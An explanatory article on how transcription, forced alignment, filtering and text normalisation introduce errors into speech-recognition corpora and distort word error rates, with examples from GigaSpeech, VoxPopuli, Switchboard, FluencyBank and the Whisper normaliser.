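# How transcription, alignment and audio conversion put errors into speech training data

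## How a recording becomes a training example

A speech corpus is a collection of recordings with text of what people said in them. Speech programs learn from such collections. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text, so a recogniser trains with the recording as its input and the text as the correct output. Speech synthesis turns text into speech. Detectors have a narrower task, such as reacting to a single phrase. VentureBeat reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, would use recordings from its Common Voice corpus to train a detector for "Hey Firefox".

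Developers call the text that comes with a recording the reference transcript and treat it as correct in training and scoring, though often nobody has checked it. Galvez, Diamos and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The People's Speech* that labelling 100,000 hours of speech by hand would cost $5 million. They spent about $3,000 and three days having programs match 52,500 hours of audio to transcripts that already existed on the web. Because programs are so much cheaper, they do most of the work of turning recordings into training examples, and each program can attach the wrong words to a sound or lose part of the signal.

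There are two common ways to build a corpus, as Bakhturina, Lavrukhin and Ginsburg (2021), in *A Toolbox for Construction and Analysis of Speech Datasets*, describe. One is to record people reading short sentences. The other starts from a long recording and its text, and cuts both into short matching pieces. Eight corpora, some of each sort, come up again and again in research on transcription errors:

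- The Linguistic Data Consortium's *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (1993) holds about five hours of read American English from 630 speakers, with the time of each word and sound marked.
- Buckeye, which Pitt, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *The Buckeye corpus of conversational speech*, describe, holds 307,000 words of spontaneous speech from 40 people in central Ohio.
- The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (1993) holds about 2,400 telephone conversations, some 260 hours; according to OpenSLR, a site that hosts speech data, its first transcripts had error rates above 10%.
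- LibriSpeech holds about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks read by volunteers, as OpenSLR describes it, and its test sets are among the most common yardsticks for recognisers.
- VoxPopuli, from Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021), in *VoxPopuli*, holds about 1,800 transcribed hours of European Parliament speeches in 16 languages, and far more without transcripts.
- GigaSpeech, from Chen, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *GigaSpeech*, holds 10,000 transcribed hours of English audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos.
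- The People's Speech holds about 31,400 hours, mostly American English, from the Internet Archive.
- Common Voice consists of sentences that volunteers read aloud and other volunteers check; Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) put it at 38,932 hours in 289 languages.

### Samples and frames

An audio file stores sound as a list of measurements of the signal. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, so a 16 kHz file has 16,000 per second. A file can only carry frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a 16 kHz file carries sound up to 8 kHz and an 8 kHz file up to 4 kHz. Recordings from the web have many different sampling rates. Of the 52,500 hours that Galvez and colleagues collected, 23,503 were at 44.1 kHz, 17,733 were at 48 kHz and 182 were at 8 kHz. No conversion can recover the frequencies above 4 kHz that are missing from the 8 kHz files.

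Most recognisers work on short overlapping stretches of the signal, called frames, rather than on individual samples. In the recognisers that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and the next one starts 10 milliseconds later. Software then converts each frame into 80 numbers, one for the sound's energy in each frequency band. At 16 kHz a frame spans 400 samples, and a ten-second clip gives 998 frames.

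The text for that clip is much shorter than its 998 frames. English at a normal pace runs to about 15 characters a second, according to Bakhturina and colleagues, so the clip has about 150 characters. The transcript doesn't show which frames go with which character. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a common training method, handles this by having the model output a character or a blank at every frame and supervising only the order of the characters. Nobody needs to mark times by hand, but when a spoken word is missing from the text, its frames are still in the audio and the model has to learn to output blanks there.

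### From podcast episode to training clip

GigaSpeech is a good corpus for following a single recording because Chen and colleagues describe every step. They collected podcast episodes only if they came with a manual transcript, and YouTube videos only if a person had written the captions.

Audio conversion comes next. Chen and colleagues converted every file to a single channel at 16 kHz with 16 bits per sample, or 256 kilobits a second, and then compressed it to 32 kilobits a second with the Opus codec. *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) converts Opus files to uncompressed ones, also with a single channel at 16 kHz.

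The podcast already has its transcript. Other corpora get theirs in different ways, which lead to different errors. In Common Voice, the transcript is the sentence the volunteer was shown, even if they misread it. VoxPopuli uses the European Parliament's transcripts of its plenary sessions, which are incomplete. In *WenetSpeech-Min* (2026), a corpus of the Chinese variety Minnan, the transcripts combine the output of several speech recognisers. Transcripts that one model produces to train another are called pseudo-labels.

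Text normalisation then rewrites all transcripts into one standard form. GigaSpeech's transcribers had each followed their own habits, so its transcripts were put into one letter case, special symbols were removed, and numbers, dates and times were spelled out. Some projects need further changes. For *Mići Princ* (2026), an audiobook in the Chakavian dialect of Croatian, the dialect's special letters had to be replaced with their nearest standard Croatian equivalents before the next step could work.

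Forced alignment finds when each word of a known transcript occurs in the recording. YouTube captions come with timestamps, but Chen and colleagues found these too unreliable for cutting up the audio, so they joined the captions into one text and aligned it with the recording from scratch. The podcast transcript had no timestamps.

Once the times are known, a program can cut the hour of audio into clips. This step, called segmentation, is needed mostly because of hardware limits. The speeches in VoxPopuli averaged 197 seconds before cutting, too long to train on efficiently. Chen and colleagues allowed a cut at any silence longer than one second, or at a punctuation mark with a pause of more than 0.2 seconds. They discarded clips of 20 seconds or more and trimmed the silence at each end to 0.15 seconds.

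The order of these steps varies. *EuroSpeech* (2025) describes pipelines that cut the audio roughly first, then match the pieces to the transcript, align them and cut again. Some projects keep better records than others. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes software that counts every recording it drops and notes the reason. The team drops a doubtful transcript rather than guess at what the speaker meant.

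The last step is filtering. A recogniser transcribes each clip, and a program measures how much the result differs from the transcript and discards the clip if the difference is too large.

### Word error rate

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference transcript in whatever way needs the fewest changes, and counts them:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

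S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words (in the reference but not in the output), I the number of inserted words (in the output but not in the reference), and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "we will send the first draft to the committee today" and the recogniser outputs "we send the first draft to a committee later today". It has deleted "will", substituted "a" for the second "the", and inserted "later". That is three errors against ten reference words, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%.

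N is the number of words in the reference alone, so WER can exceed 100%. Bakhturina and colleagues found a Common Voice clip whose reference was the single word "six", but the recogniser output "six i have six plus three grandchildren". The six inserted words give a WER of 600%. The character error rate (CER), calculated the same way over characters, is 1,200%.

*CHILDES-Aligned* (2026), a corpus of children's speech, treats many insertions as a sign that the transcript leaves out speech, and many deletions as a sign that it includes words nobody spoke. It drops a clip if either count exceeds a quarter of the number of reference words.

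Cut-offs vary widely between corpora. For podcasts and YouTube in its largest training set, GigaSpeech allows a WER of at most 4%, so any clip shorter than 25 words (about ten seconds of speech) has to match exactly. VoxPopuli allows a CER of 20%, and The People's Speech, the loosest of the three, allows 50%. When Galvez and colleagues had a trained transcriber retype 100 random clips from The People's Speech, 34 references were perfect, 22 had a WER of 1 to 8%, and 44 had a WER of 8 to 35%. They attribute the errors to an aligner that sometimes missed the start or end of the text belonging to a clip.

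A strict filter can discard correct transcripts, because it only detects disagreement between a transcript and a recogniser's output, and the recogniser may be wrong. It can also remove a whole style of speech. Chen and colleagues noticed that transcribers habitually left out "um", "and" and repeated words, and that discarding every such clip would have narrowed the corpus. For the 10,000-hour set, they therefore let the program add these words to the reference.

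### Random, systematic and speaker-dependent errors

Any mismatch between a recording and its training label is label noise, but a model can learn different things from different kinds of mismatch.

Some transcription errors are random. One GigaSpeech transcriber typed "thank for this food and this day" where the speaker had said "thank you". This was a typing slip, and the same transcriber would probably get the next "thank you" right.

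Systematic errors recur under the same conditions. In the European Parliament, speakers often open with "thank you, Mr President", and VoxPopuli's English references regularly omit the "thank you". Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, repeated the original collection procedure on recordings from June 2026 and got the same omission, so it is not limited to one batch. A model can learn an omission like this as though it were a spelling rule, whereas a random error can only make it less certain of the answer.

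The rate of other errors depends on who is speaking. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) describes a Dutch child who broke off in the middle of the word "blazen". The recogniser transcribed the whole word. One clip cannot show a difference in rate between groups, but a recogniser that fills in broken-off words will make more errors for people who break off more words, and children who are learning to read are likely to be among them. An average hides this difference. For example, a corpus with a label error rate of 20% for one speaker in twenty and 2% for the rest has an overall rate of only 2.9%.

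The categories overlap. For example, completing a broken-off word is a systematic error that also affects some speakers more than others.

### Why nothing signals the errors

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the reference transcript. The computation cannot tell a bad reference from a good one, so the loss goes down during training either way. If the speaker says "thank you, Mr President" and the reference has only "Mr President", a model that outputs all four words has a higher loss than one that drops the first two. Bakhturina and colleagues saw this effect in their own early recognisers, which could turn a spoken "two fifty six" into "two hundred and fifty six" after training on badly normalised numbers.

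Developers keep some data out of training to catch such errors, but that data has usually been through the same pipeline. Wang and colleagues aligned and filtered all of their transcribed clips before dividing them into training, development and test sets. They made sure that no speaker appeared in more than one set, which keeps a model from benefiting from familiar voices but does nothing about an omission that all three sets share. They then used the loss on held-out data to choose which version of each model to evaluate. *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) draws all three sets from clips that two volunteers have approved, and its experiments used the loss on the development set to decide when to stop training.

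Volunteers' votes catch some bad clips but miss others. Among approved English clips, Bakhturina and colleagues found recordings of nothing but noise, recordings that stopped mid-sentence, and one whose reference transcript was "undefined", although a speech recogniser transcribed it as a sentence about the desert. Cleaning removed only 37 of 1,975 hours, but the filter could only catch clips where the recogniser's output differed greatly from the reference.

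VoxPopuli is the clearest example of how far wrong reference transcripts can distort a test score. Lebryk and colleagues checked its English test set with four recognisers and counted a reference as wrong only where all four agreed against it. They found errors in 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words, and 93% of the errors they flagged also appear in a set of corrections made by people. A recogniser that wrote down exactly what the speakers said would therefore have a WER of about 3%, and it could score lower only by reproducing errors in the references. Of the 11 models they tested, the six with the lowest WERs (5.4 to 5.8%) reproduced between 18 and 30% of the wrong references, while no model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10%. The sample of models is small, and the team does not know how this behaviour arises in training, but a better score on this test set does not necessarily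 mean more accurate transcription.

The obvious remedy is to have people transcribe the test set again. Chen and colleagues had professional transcribers do this for GigaSpeech's development and test sets, 52.8 hours in all. The other 10,000 hours kept the pipeline's labels.

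## What counts as a correct transcript and how often people write one

When someone reads a sentence aloud, the sentence can serve as the reference transcript unless they misread it. Conversation has no script, and people hesitate, repeat themselves and break off in the middle of words, so the transcriber has to decide how much of that to write down.

### Verbatim, intended and edited transcripts

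Linguists call these interruptions disfluencies. A verbatim transcript keeps all of them, including repetitions, word fragments and fillers such as "um". An intended transcript contains only what the speaker meant to say. For an edited transcript, the writer also reworks the text for readers, for instance by correcting grammar or cutting things that add little. Suppose a speaker says "so we we uh we can't um approve it this this year". A verbatim transcript has all twelve words. The intended transcript is "so we can't approve it this year", and an edited one might be "We cannot approve it this year".

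Subtitles and parliamentary records are usually edited. Corpus builders like them because somebody has already paid for them, but their wording can differ noticeably from what was said. The "thank you" missing from VoxPopuli is a small example, while Standard German subtitles for Swiss German speech are closer to a translation.

*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives the example of a two-second recording of a person who stutters. One recogniser outputs "and I got it" and another outputs "and i got i i got it". If the speaker said all seven words, the short output has three deletions against a verbatim reference (43% WER) and the long one has no errors. Against an intended reference of four words, the short output has no errors and the long one has three insertions (75% WER).

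Someone dictating an article wants the intended transcript, while a speech therapist looking for the words that trigger a stutter needs the verbatim one. The survey in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) found that people who stutter preferred intended transcripts and speech-language pathologists relied on verbatim ones. Researchers rarely state which they are using. Toyin and colleagues reviewed recognition papers from four main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that scored stuttered speech against both. This is partly because corpora of real stuttered speech often come with a single reference, typically the intended one.

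Two careful people can write different verbatim transcripts of the same sounds, so a verbatim transcript isn't the one true record that other transcripts simplify. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, found that many of their verbatim recogniser's remaining errors were differences of this kind, such as "t- trr- transformer" against "d- tr- transformer", where the recording doesn't settle which is right. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, use the term "transcription style" for the choices a transcriber makes wherever there are several reasonable ways to write what was said. Cieri (2006), in *What is Quality?*, a talk from the Linguistic Data Consortium, said of language data in general that the usual picture of quality as a single line from bad to good is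 inaccurate in many cases.

Transcription style alone can change word error rate (WER) by several points. Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and intended references that had the same content words for the same audio. For meetings and other conversational corpora, they produced the intended reference by having GPT-4o, a language model, remove the disfluencies from the verbatim one. The two references differ by 3.7% WER on TED-LIUM, a corpus of talks, and by 12.1% on AMI, a corpus of meetings, although neither contains a recognition error. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, scored 5.7% or 7.3% on TED-LIUM depending on the reference, but missed 3.8% of the content words either way.

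On AMI, Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of Whisper's WER to style. They subtract the share of missing content words from the WER and count the rest as style. The rest includes words Whisper invented, so style's true share is probably somewhat lower.

McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, but people wrote all of their reference transcripts. They work at Rev, a transcription company that offers verbatim transcripts and, by default, transcripts lightly edited for readability. They had one transcript of each kind for 16 hours of podcasts. OpenAI's commercial recogniser had a WER of 11.21% against the verbatim transcript and 9.62% against the edited one. When they merged the two transcripts so that a recogniser could match either version wherever the two differed, the WER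 fell to 5.45%.

Some of that fall is arithmetic, because accepting more answers can only lower the best possible score, and the merged reference also accepts any mistake that either transcriber made. On the words that both transcripts share, though, the WER was 4.43%, so the recogniser was a good deal more accurate than either single reference suggested. Rev's own recogniser shows the effect even more clearly, because users can switch it between styles:

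| Rev recogniser | Verbatim reference | Edited reference | Merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim setting | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% |
| Edited setting | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% |

With only the verbatim reference, the verbatim setting looks over four points better. With only the edited one, it looks over five points worse.

### Eleven recognisers scored against two references

Toyin and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference also changes which recogniser performs best. They ran 11 publicly available models, with no further training, on 3,430 interview clips from FluencyBank, a corpus of English speech from people who stutter. FluencyBank Timestamped, a version of the corpus, has both a verbatim and an intended transcript for each clip. Before scoring, they removed punctuation and case differences but kept repeated words and fillers.

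| Model | Type | WER, intended | WER, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | encoder-decoder | 13.85% | 21.95% |
| Whisper Large v3 | encoder-decoder | 16.13% | 25.01% |
| NVIDIA Transducer | transducer | 23.84% | 28.30% |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | CTC | 25.60% | 25.49% |
| NVIDIA CTC | CTC | 27.43% | 17.20% |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | CTC | 30.75% | 28.10% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | CTC | 34.26% | 34.75% |
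| HuBERT Large | CTC | 39.00% | 34.73% |
| SpeechBrain Streaming | CTC | 47.08% | 42.81% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | encoder-decoder | 72.60% | 62.13% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | CTC with attention | 72.76% | 66.04% |

Canary-1B-v2 has the lowest word error rate (WER) on intended text, at 13.85%. The model listed as NVIDIA CTC has the lowest WER on verbatim text, at 17.20%, but ranks fifth on intended text. A company that wants clean captions and a clinic that wants a record of each stutter should therefore pick different software, and a single published WER would mislead one of them.

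Toyin and colleagues expected this kind of difference because of how the models work. A CTC model relies mainly on the sound at each frame and doesn't take into account the text it has already produced, so if a speaker says "i" three times, it tends to write all three. An encoder-decoder model such as Canary or Whisper uses the whole recording and predicts each piece of the transcript partly from the text so far. It therefore works partly like a language model, and because "and i got i i got it" is unlikely as written English, it can drift towards a smoother sentence. A transducer also uses the text so far, but in a streaming design it has only the sound up to the current moment.

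The NVIDIA models offer the best evidence for this, because most of them were trained on the same collection of data. Canary and the transducer do better on intended text, by 8.1 and 4.5 points, and NVIDIA CTC does better on verbatim text, by 10.2. But the pattern is inconsistent. FastConformer, also an NVIDIA model trained with CTC, scores practically the same on both. Wav2Vec2, another CTC model, is slightly better on intended text. The SpeechBrain Transformer, an encoder-decoder, is over ten points better on verbatim text, but it gets most words wrong, so its result is weak evidence. The verbatim reference is also longer, so the same number of errors gives a lower WER against it, which slightly favours verbatim scores throughout the table.

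Training data can produce the same split. Wagner and colleagues trained copies of Whisper medium, an encoder-decoder model, on mixtures ranging from 0 to 100% verbatim transcripts. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model writes down most of the disfluencies in the recordings and few that aren't there. When between 15 and 85% of the training transcripts were verbatim, the models sometimes wrote disfluencies and sometimes dropped them, and users could not control which. The team then added a marker to each training example showing whether its transcript was verbatim. With the marker, F1 stayed at about 80% for every mixture. Without it, a model trained on 10% verbatim data reached 2%.

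A further experiment suggests that Whisper could already detect disfluencies. The team froze the entire model and trained only the new markers, which raised F1 from 12% to 53% on English and from 10% to 79% on a set of 202 German recordings, even though the verbatim training data was all English. So an encoder-decoder model can write verbatim text if its input includes a signal to do so. Without such a signal, ordinary Whisper is unstable on disfluent speech. When the team had it produce ten alternative transcripts of each disfluent meeting recording, the two that differed most were typically about 15% apart in characters, compared with zero for clean audiobook speech.

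The training method probably biases models toward one transcript style, but the evidence comes from a few models that also differ in size and design. The effect of transcript style in the data is better established, because Wagner and colleagues changed the data and kept the model the same. Neither team ran the matching experiment with a CTC model.

Scores also don't show what the errors look like. One FluencyBank speaker says "i had the th the th th therapy", for which the intended transcript is "i had therapy". NVIDIA CTC wrote "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi", which keeps the rhythm of the stutter but loses the word "therapy". Canary wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." These are all real words, so a reader without the recording would have little reason to suspect that the speaker never said half of them. Both models made the most errors on repeated syllable fragments and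 repeated stretches of several syllables, and the fewest on drawn-out sounds.

### How much human transcribers differ

For a long time, the standard figure for human error in transcribing telephone conversations was 4%. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced it to a paper that gives a "personal communication" as its only source. Better numbers came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which had people transcribe the same telephone calls more than once. Very careful transcripts of the same calls differed by 4.1 to 4.5%, while transcripts made with the quicker, cheaper method used for most of the Fisher corpus of telephone calls differed by 9.6%.

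These are disagreements between transcribers, and there is no third text to show who was right. In *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), also at the Consortium, compared the two methods in three languages and five genres. They found that careful transcribers agree more, and that transcribers agree more on planned speech than on spontaneous speech.

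*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft measured a human error rate to compare with its recogniser's. Microsoft already sent audio to a commercial transcription vendor every week. One transcriber wrote each text from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. One week the team included a standard test set from NIST, the US standards agency, without telling the transcribers. The set has two parts: calls between strangers on an assigned topic, from Switchboard, and calls between friends and family, from CallHome. Against the NIST references, the vendor's word error rate (WER) was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's recogniser scored 5.8% and 11.0%.

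IBM thought the Switchboard figure was too high, so it ran its own test with Appen, an Australian transcription company (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). It chose transcribers based on their past work and had them learn the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three people each transcribed all the audio independently, taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of it, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked each version. The checked transcripts had WERs of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6% on Switchboard and 6.8, 7.6 and 7.8% on CallHome. IBM reported the best of the three, 5.1% and 6.8%, as its human benchmark.

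| Protocol | Material | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Careful transcription, Linguistic Data Consortium | telephone calls | 4.1–4.5% between transcribers |
| Quick transcription, Linguistic Data Consortium | telephone calls | 9.6% between transcribers |
| Ordinary vendor work, two passes (Xiong and colleagues) | Switchboard / CallHome | 5.9% / 11.3% against the reference |
| Best of three transcribers, plus a checker (Saon and colleagues) | Switchboard / CallHome | 5.1% / 6.8% against the reference |
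| Three people correcting one automatic draft (Gref and colleagues) | German interviews | 8.7% between transcribers |

The two companies' results nearly agree on Switchboard but differ widely on CallHome. Saon and colleagues attribute the gap to omitted words. On CallHome, "I" was missing 73 times from the Microsoft vendor's transcripts and 20 times from IBM's best transcript, and "and" was missing 59 times and 18 times, respectively. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on the Microsoft test, suggest that context helped IBM's transcribers. They could listen to whole conversations, while Microsoft's had short, separate pieces from one side of the call. Context matters more in calls between relatives, who leave a lot unsaid, than in calls between strangers.

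Both numbers depend on how the teams handled the human transcripts, so neither is a natural limit. IBM picked its transcriber by the score on the test itself, which makes people look slightly more accurate than they are. Microsoft's team adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to match the conventions of the references, which Stolcke and Droppo describe as "cheating" on the humans' behalf. More transcribers, or permission to confer, would presumably lower the rates further. Human error rates in ordinary corpora are probably higher, since few corpora get even the two passes that Microsoft's vendor made. Xiong and colleagues pointed out that most of their training data came from quick transcription, with its 9.6% disagreement, so their recogniser had a lower error rate than the text it learned from.

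Transcripts differ more when the transcribers aren't professionals. Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues (2022), in *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews*, gave three staff members of a German history museum the same automatic draft of ten hours of interviews and asked each to correct it. The corrected transcripts differed by 8.7% on average, even though the audio was clear and the staff could watch the video. They would probably have differed more without a shared draft. On one part of the data, the error rate of the team's recogniser was 16.6% or 18.5%, depending on whose corrections served as the reference. Crowd workers vary even more. Pavlichenko, Stelmakh and Ustalov (2021), in *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY*, rejected applicants with a WER above 40% on ten trial recordings, which excluded 36% of them.

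People also correct what they hear without noticing. Gref and colleagues observed that transcribers tend to write what they understood and leave out slips of the tongue that a recogniser would copy. In *Slips and errors in spoken data transcription* (2006), 20 people transcribed short utterances after hearing them one to four times, and their errors tended to change the wording but keep the meaning. Such errors are hard to spot because the sentence still makes sense.

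### Which differences are mistakes

Some differences between transcripts are mistakes. In both companies' tests, the most common human errors involved short words that are easy to miss or confuse, such as writing "was" for "is" or leaving out "it". Other differences come from conventions. In the German interviews, two of the transcribers differed 61 times over "habe" and "hab", the full and clipped forms of "have", and 61 times over whether to capitalize "sie". One of them also paid closer attention to "äh", the German "uh". They both wrote it in the same place 675 times but differed over it 159 times.

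Some words also can't be transcribed correctly from the sound alone. One of the most common human "errors" on CallHome involves a name spelled "Bentsy" in the reference. Microsoft's transcribers wrote "Bensi" seven times and IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times. "Benji" is a mishearing, but "Bensi" is a fair guess at a name the transcriber had never seen written down.

Other errors come from software. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected the reference files for the Switchboard test and traced the vast majority of their changes to a single script that converts the transcripts from one file format to another. Microsoft and IBM measured human transcription accuracy on the same benchmark, so the script may account for some of the errors they counted against their transcribers.

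The share of differences between transcripts attributed to convention depends on who classifies them. Zayats, Tran and colleagues (2019) report in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* that the Linguistic Data Consortium classed 95% of the disagreements between its careful transcribers as judgement calls. These included contractions and disfluencies, but also speech that was fast or hard to make out, which another researcher might have counted as mishearing. Heuser and colleagues compared several professional transcripts of interviews with African American speakers, where dialect grammar adds further choices. The stylistic categories they identified covered just under 30% of the differences. For the German interviews, ignoring hesitations and capital letters lowered the average difference from 8.7% to 7.6%, so those two conventions account for about an eighth of it.

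Clean-up rules can remove only some of the differences caused by transcription conventions. McNamara and colleagues applied the usual rules to the podcast transcripts and the recogniser's output, deleting "um", standardising numbers and spelling, and removing stutters, repeated words and phrases such as "you know". This lowered the WER against the verbatim transcript from 11.21% to 9.23%, still well above the 5.45% they got by accepting a match with either transcript. The differences the rules missed included repetitions of three or more words and overlapping speech, which the verbatim transcriber had written out and the recogniser had skipped.

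### Switchboard transcribed twice

The most detailed evidence on where transcribers go wrong comes from Switchboard, because people have transcribed it so many times. *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora* compares some of the versions. A later version from the Linguistic Data Consortium matched only 89.2% of the words when scored against the original transcripts, mostly because it contained words that the originals lacked. Researchers at Mississippi State University then corrected the corpus transcripts by hand, marking each word they added, removed or changed.

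Zayats and colleagues compared the Mississippi State text with an earlier version from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated for grammar. The Treebank version covers 1,126 of the conversations, about 1.3 million words, with disfluencies marked by hand. The two versions differ in 5% of words, and about half of the differences are substitutions.

The Mississippi State project had estimated that it cut errors from about 10% to 2%. Zayats and colleagues give two possible reasons for their smaller figure: they left out differences that came only from the guidelines, and the Treebank's editors had already fixed some of the original errors. The guidelines differed quite a lot. Mississippi State's transcribers wrote "gonna" and "naw" where the earlier ones wrote "going to" and "no", used contractions freely, and wrote down a broken-off word even if they couldn't tell what the speaker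 meant to say, so their text has about 2.5 times as many fragments. Most of the added fragments are a single sound long, and leaving those out reduces the difference only from 5% to 4.7%.

The remaining differences are concentrated in certain kinds of words. Zayats and colleagues treated the later transcript as correct and looked at which words the earlier transcribers had missed or wrongly added. In general, the more common a word is, the larger its share of the errors. But fragments and small conversational words such as "uh", "uh-huh" and "yeah" have more errors than other words of the same frequency. Transcribers seldom missed "um" and almost never added it, but they often wrote something else in its place. Earlier work on the corpus had found that people who transcribed only a few conversations made many more errors on "um" and "uh" than people who had transcribed a lot.

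Transcribers also tend to omit words in disfluent speech. When a speaker repeats or corrects something, the omitted words tend to be from the first version, which the speaker then replaces. For example, one speaker said "and also the whole the whole thing", and the earlier transcript has "and also the whole whole thing". To measure this, Zayats and colleagues took the logarithm of a ratio: the share of omitted words that fall in a given type of stretch, divided by the share of all words that do. Zero means that words in that type of stretch are omitted as often as words overall. The value was 0.61 for repetitions, 0.70 for corrections and -0.19 for fluent speech.

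Listeners often seem to notice that something went wrong without catching every word, as when "I I I" becomes "I I", but many disfluencies are missing from the transcript altogether. To count them, the team needed disfluency markings for the corrected text, but the hand markings had been made on the old text. They transferred those markings automatically, and where the words had changed, a program chose new markings that had to fit the hand markings nearby. As a check, they then marked 453 sentences by hand. In those sentences, the old version contained 72% of the points where a speaker broke off, and the transferred version contained 92%.

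The team also tested whether the corrections improve a disfluency detector, a model that marks the words a speaker went on to repeat or replace. Such a detector is useful for turning verbatim text into intended text. They trained the same detector twice, once on the original Switchboard text and markings and once on the corrected ones. On the 453 hand-corrected sentences, the detector had an F1 of 89.73 when trained on the corrected data and 88.69 when trained on the original.

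The detector trained on the original data did better on the other two versions of the test labels. It scored 87.80 against 87.23 with the original labels on the full test set, and 88.67 against 86.96 with the automatically transferred labels. A developer who had only the original test labels would have concluded that cleaning the training data did nothing or did slight harm. The hand-corrected sentences are the most trustworthy of the three versions, but a one-point lead on 453 sentences is weak evidence that the corrected training data is better. If it were simply better, it is odd that the detector trained on it lost on test labels corrected by the same procedure.

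## Errors from putting transcripts into a standard form

Developers normalise a corpus's transcripts before training, and the model learns to write in the resulting form, including any mistakes made in normalising. They also normalise the reference and the recogniser's output before scoring, often with the same program. Normalising before scoring changes the WER but not the recogniser, so a mistake at this stage misleads people comparing scores.

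*Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of standardised transcripts on training and scoring separately, using speech from nine people with Down syndrome in a Google corpus of disordered speech. Reviewers standardised 72% of each person's transcripts on average. About 95% of their corrections concerned punctuation, capitals and other formatting, and fewer than 5% of utterances needed a different word. Training on the corrected text made no statistically significant difference. Scoring against it lowered the WER for seven speakers, by up to 4.5 points, and raised it for two, by less than a point. With only nine speakers, the test could have missed a small benefit from training on the corrected text.

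### The Whisper normaliser

Many published scores depend on the normaliser that OpenAI released with Whisper. For English, the program converts everything to lower case and then takes twelve steps, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, list:

1. Delete anything in square brackets.
2. Delete anything in parentheses.
3. Delete "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um".
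4. Delete spaces before apostrophes.
5. Expand contractions and titles ("won't" to "will not", "Dr" to "doctor").
6. Delete commas between digits.
7. Delete full stops unless a digit follows.
8. Delete accents and other symbols, except full stops, percent signs and currency signs.
9. Write numbers and sums of money in digits ("ten thousand dollars" becomes "$10000").
10. Change British spellings to American ones.
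11. Delete any remaining symbols that aren't part of a number.
12. Reduce each run of spaces to one.

Suppose the reference is "um doctor patel said the colour won't change before june nineteen ninety eight" and the recogniser outputs "Dr. Patel said the color will not change before July 1998." Without normalisation, only "said", "the", "change" and "before" match. The remaining words produce six substitutions, three deletions and one insertion against 13 reference words, a word error rate of 77%.

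In the reference, the program deletes "um", expands "won't", turns the year into "1998" and changes "colour" to "color". In the output, it expands "Dr" and deletes the full stops. Both texts now have eleven words and differ only in "june" and "july", the recogniser's one real error, so the WER is 1/11, or 9%. This is slightly higher than one error against the original 13 words would give, because turning a spoken year into digits shortens the reference.

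### Where each operation goes wrong

Lower-casing turns "US" into "us" and "Polish" into "polish". This seldom affects scoring, because a correctly recognised word usually matches with or without lower-casing. It matters more in training, because a model trained only on lower-case text can't write names with capital letters.

Deleting punctuation can split words. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, give the example of "The meeting is at 10 am", which a recogniser might write with "10 a.m." The normaliser turns "10 a.m." into "10 a m", which counts as two errors against six reference words, a WER of 33%, for a transcript that any reader would accept.

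Some contractions are ambiguous, so the rules that expand them can pick the wrong word. "She'd" can mean "she had" or "she would", and the program chooses "had" only before "been", "gone" and "done". According to a comment in the code, the rule should cover all past participles, but that is harder. If a recogniser writes "she'd seen it" and the reference is "she had seen it", the program expands the recogniser's version to "she would seen it" and counts an error.

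Deleting fillers can also remove real words. The normaliser deletes the unit from "0.01 mm" because "mm" is on its list of hesitations. Hugging Face, which runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, has published a version that extends the list from six fillers to twenty. The longer list includes "hum", so "the hum of the engine" becomes "the of the engine".

Numbers cause the largest errors. Kacprzak and Fraś show that "It's twelve twenty-five" becomes "it is 1225", while "It's 12:25" becomes "it is 12 25". The program also deletes commas before it looks for numbers, so "One hundred, two, one, one" becomes the single number 10211. A recogniser that correctly writes "100, 2, 1, 1" then has a word error rate of 400%.

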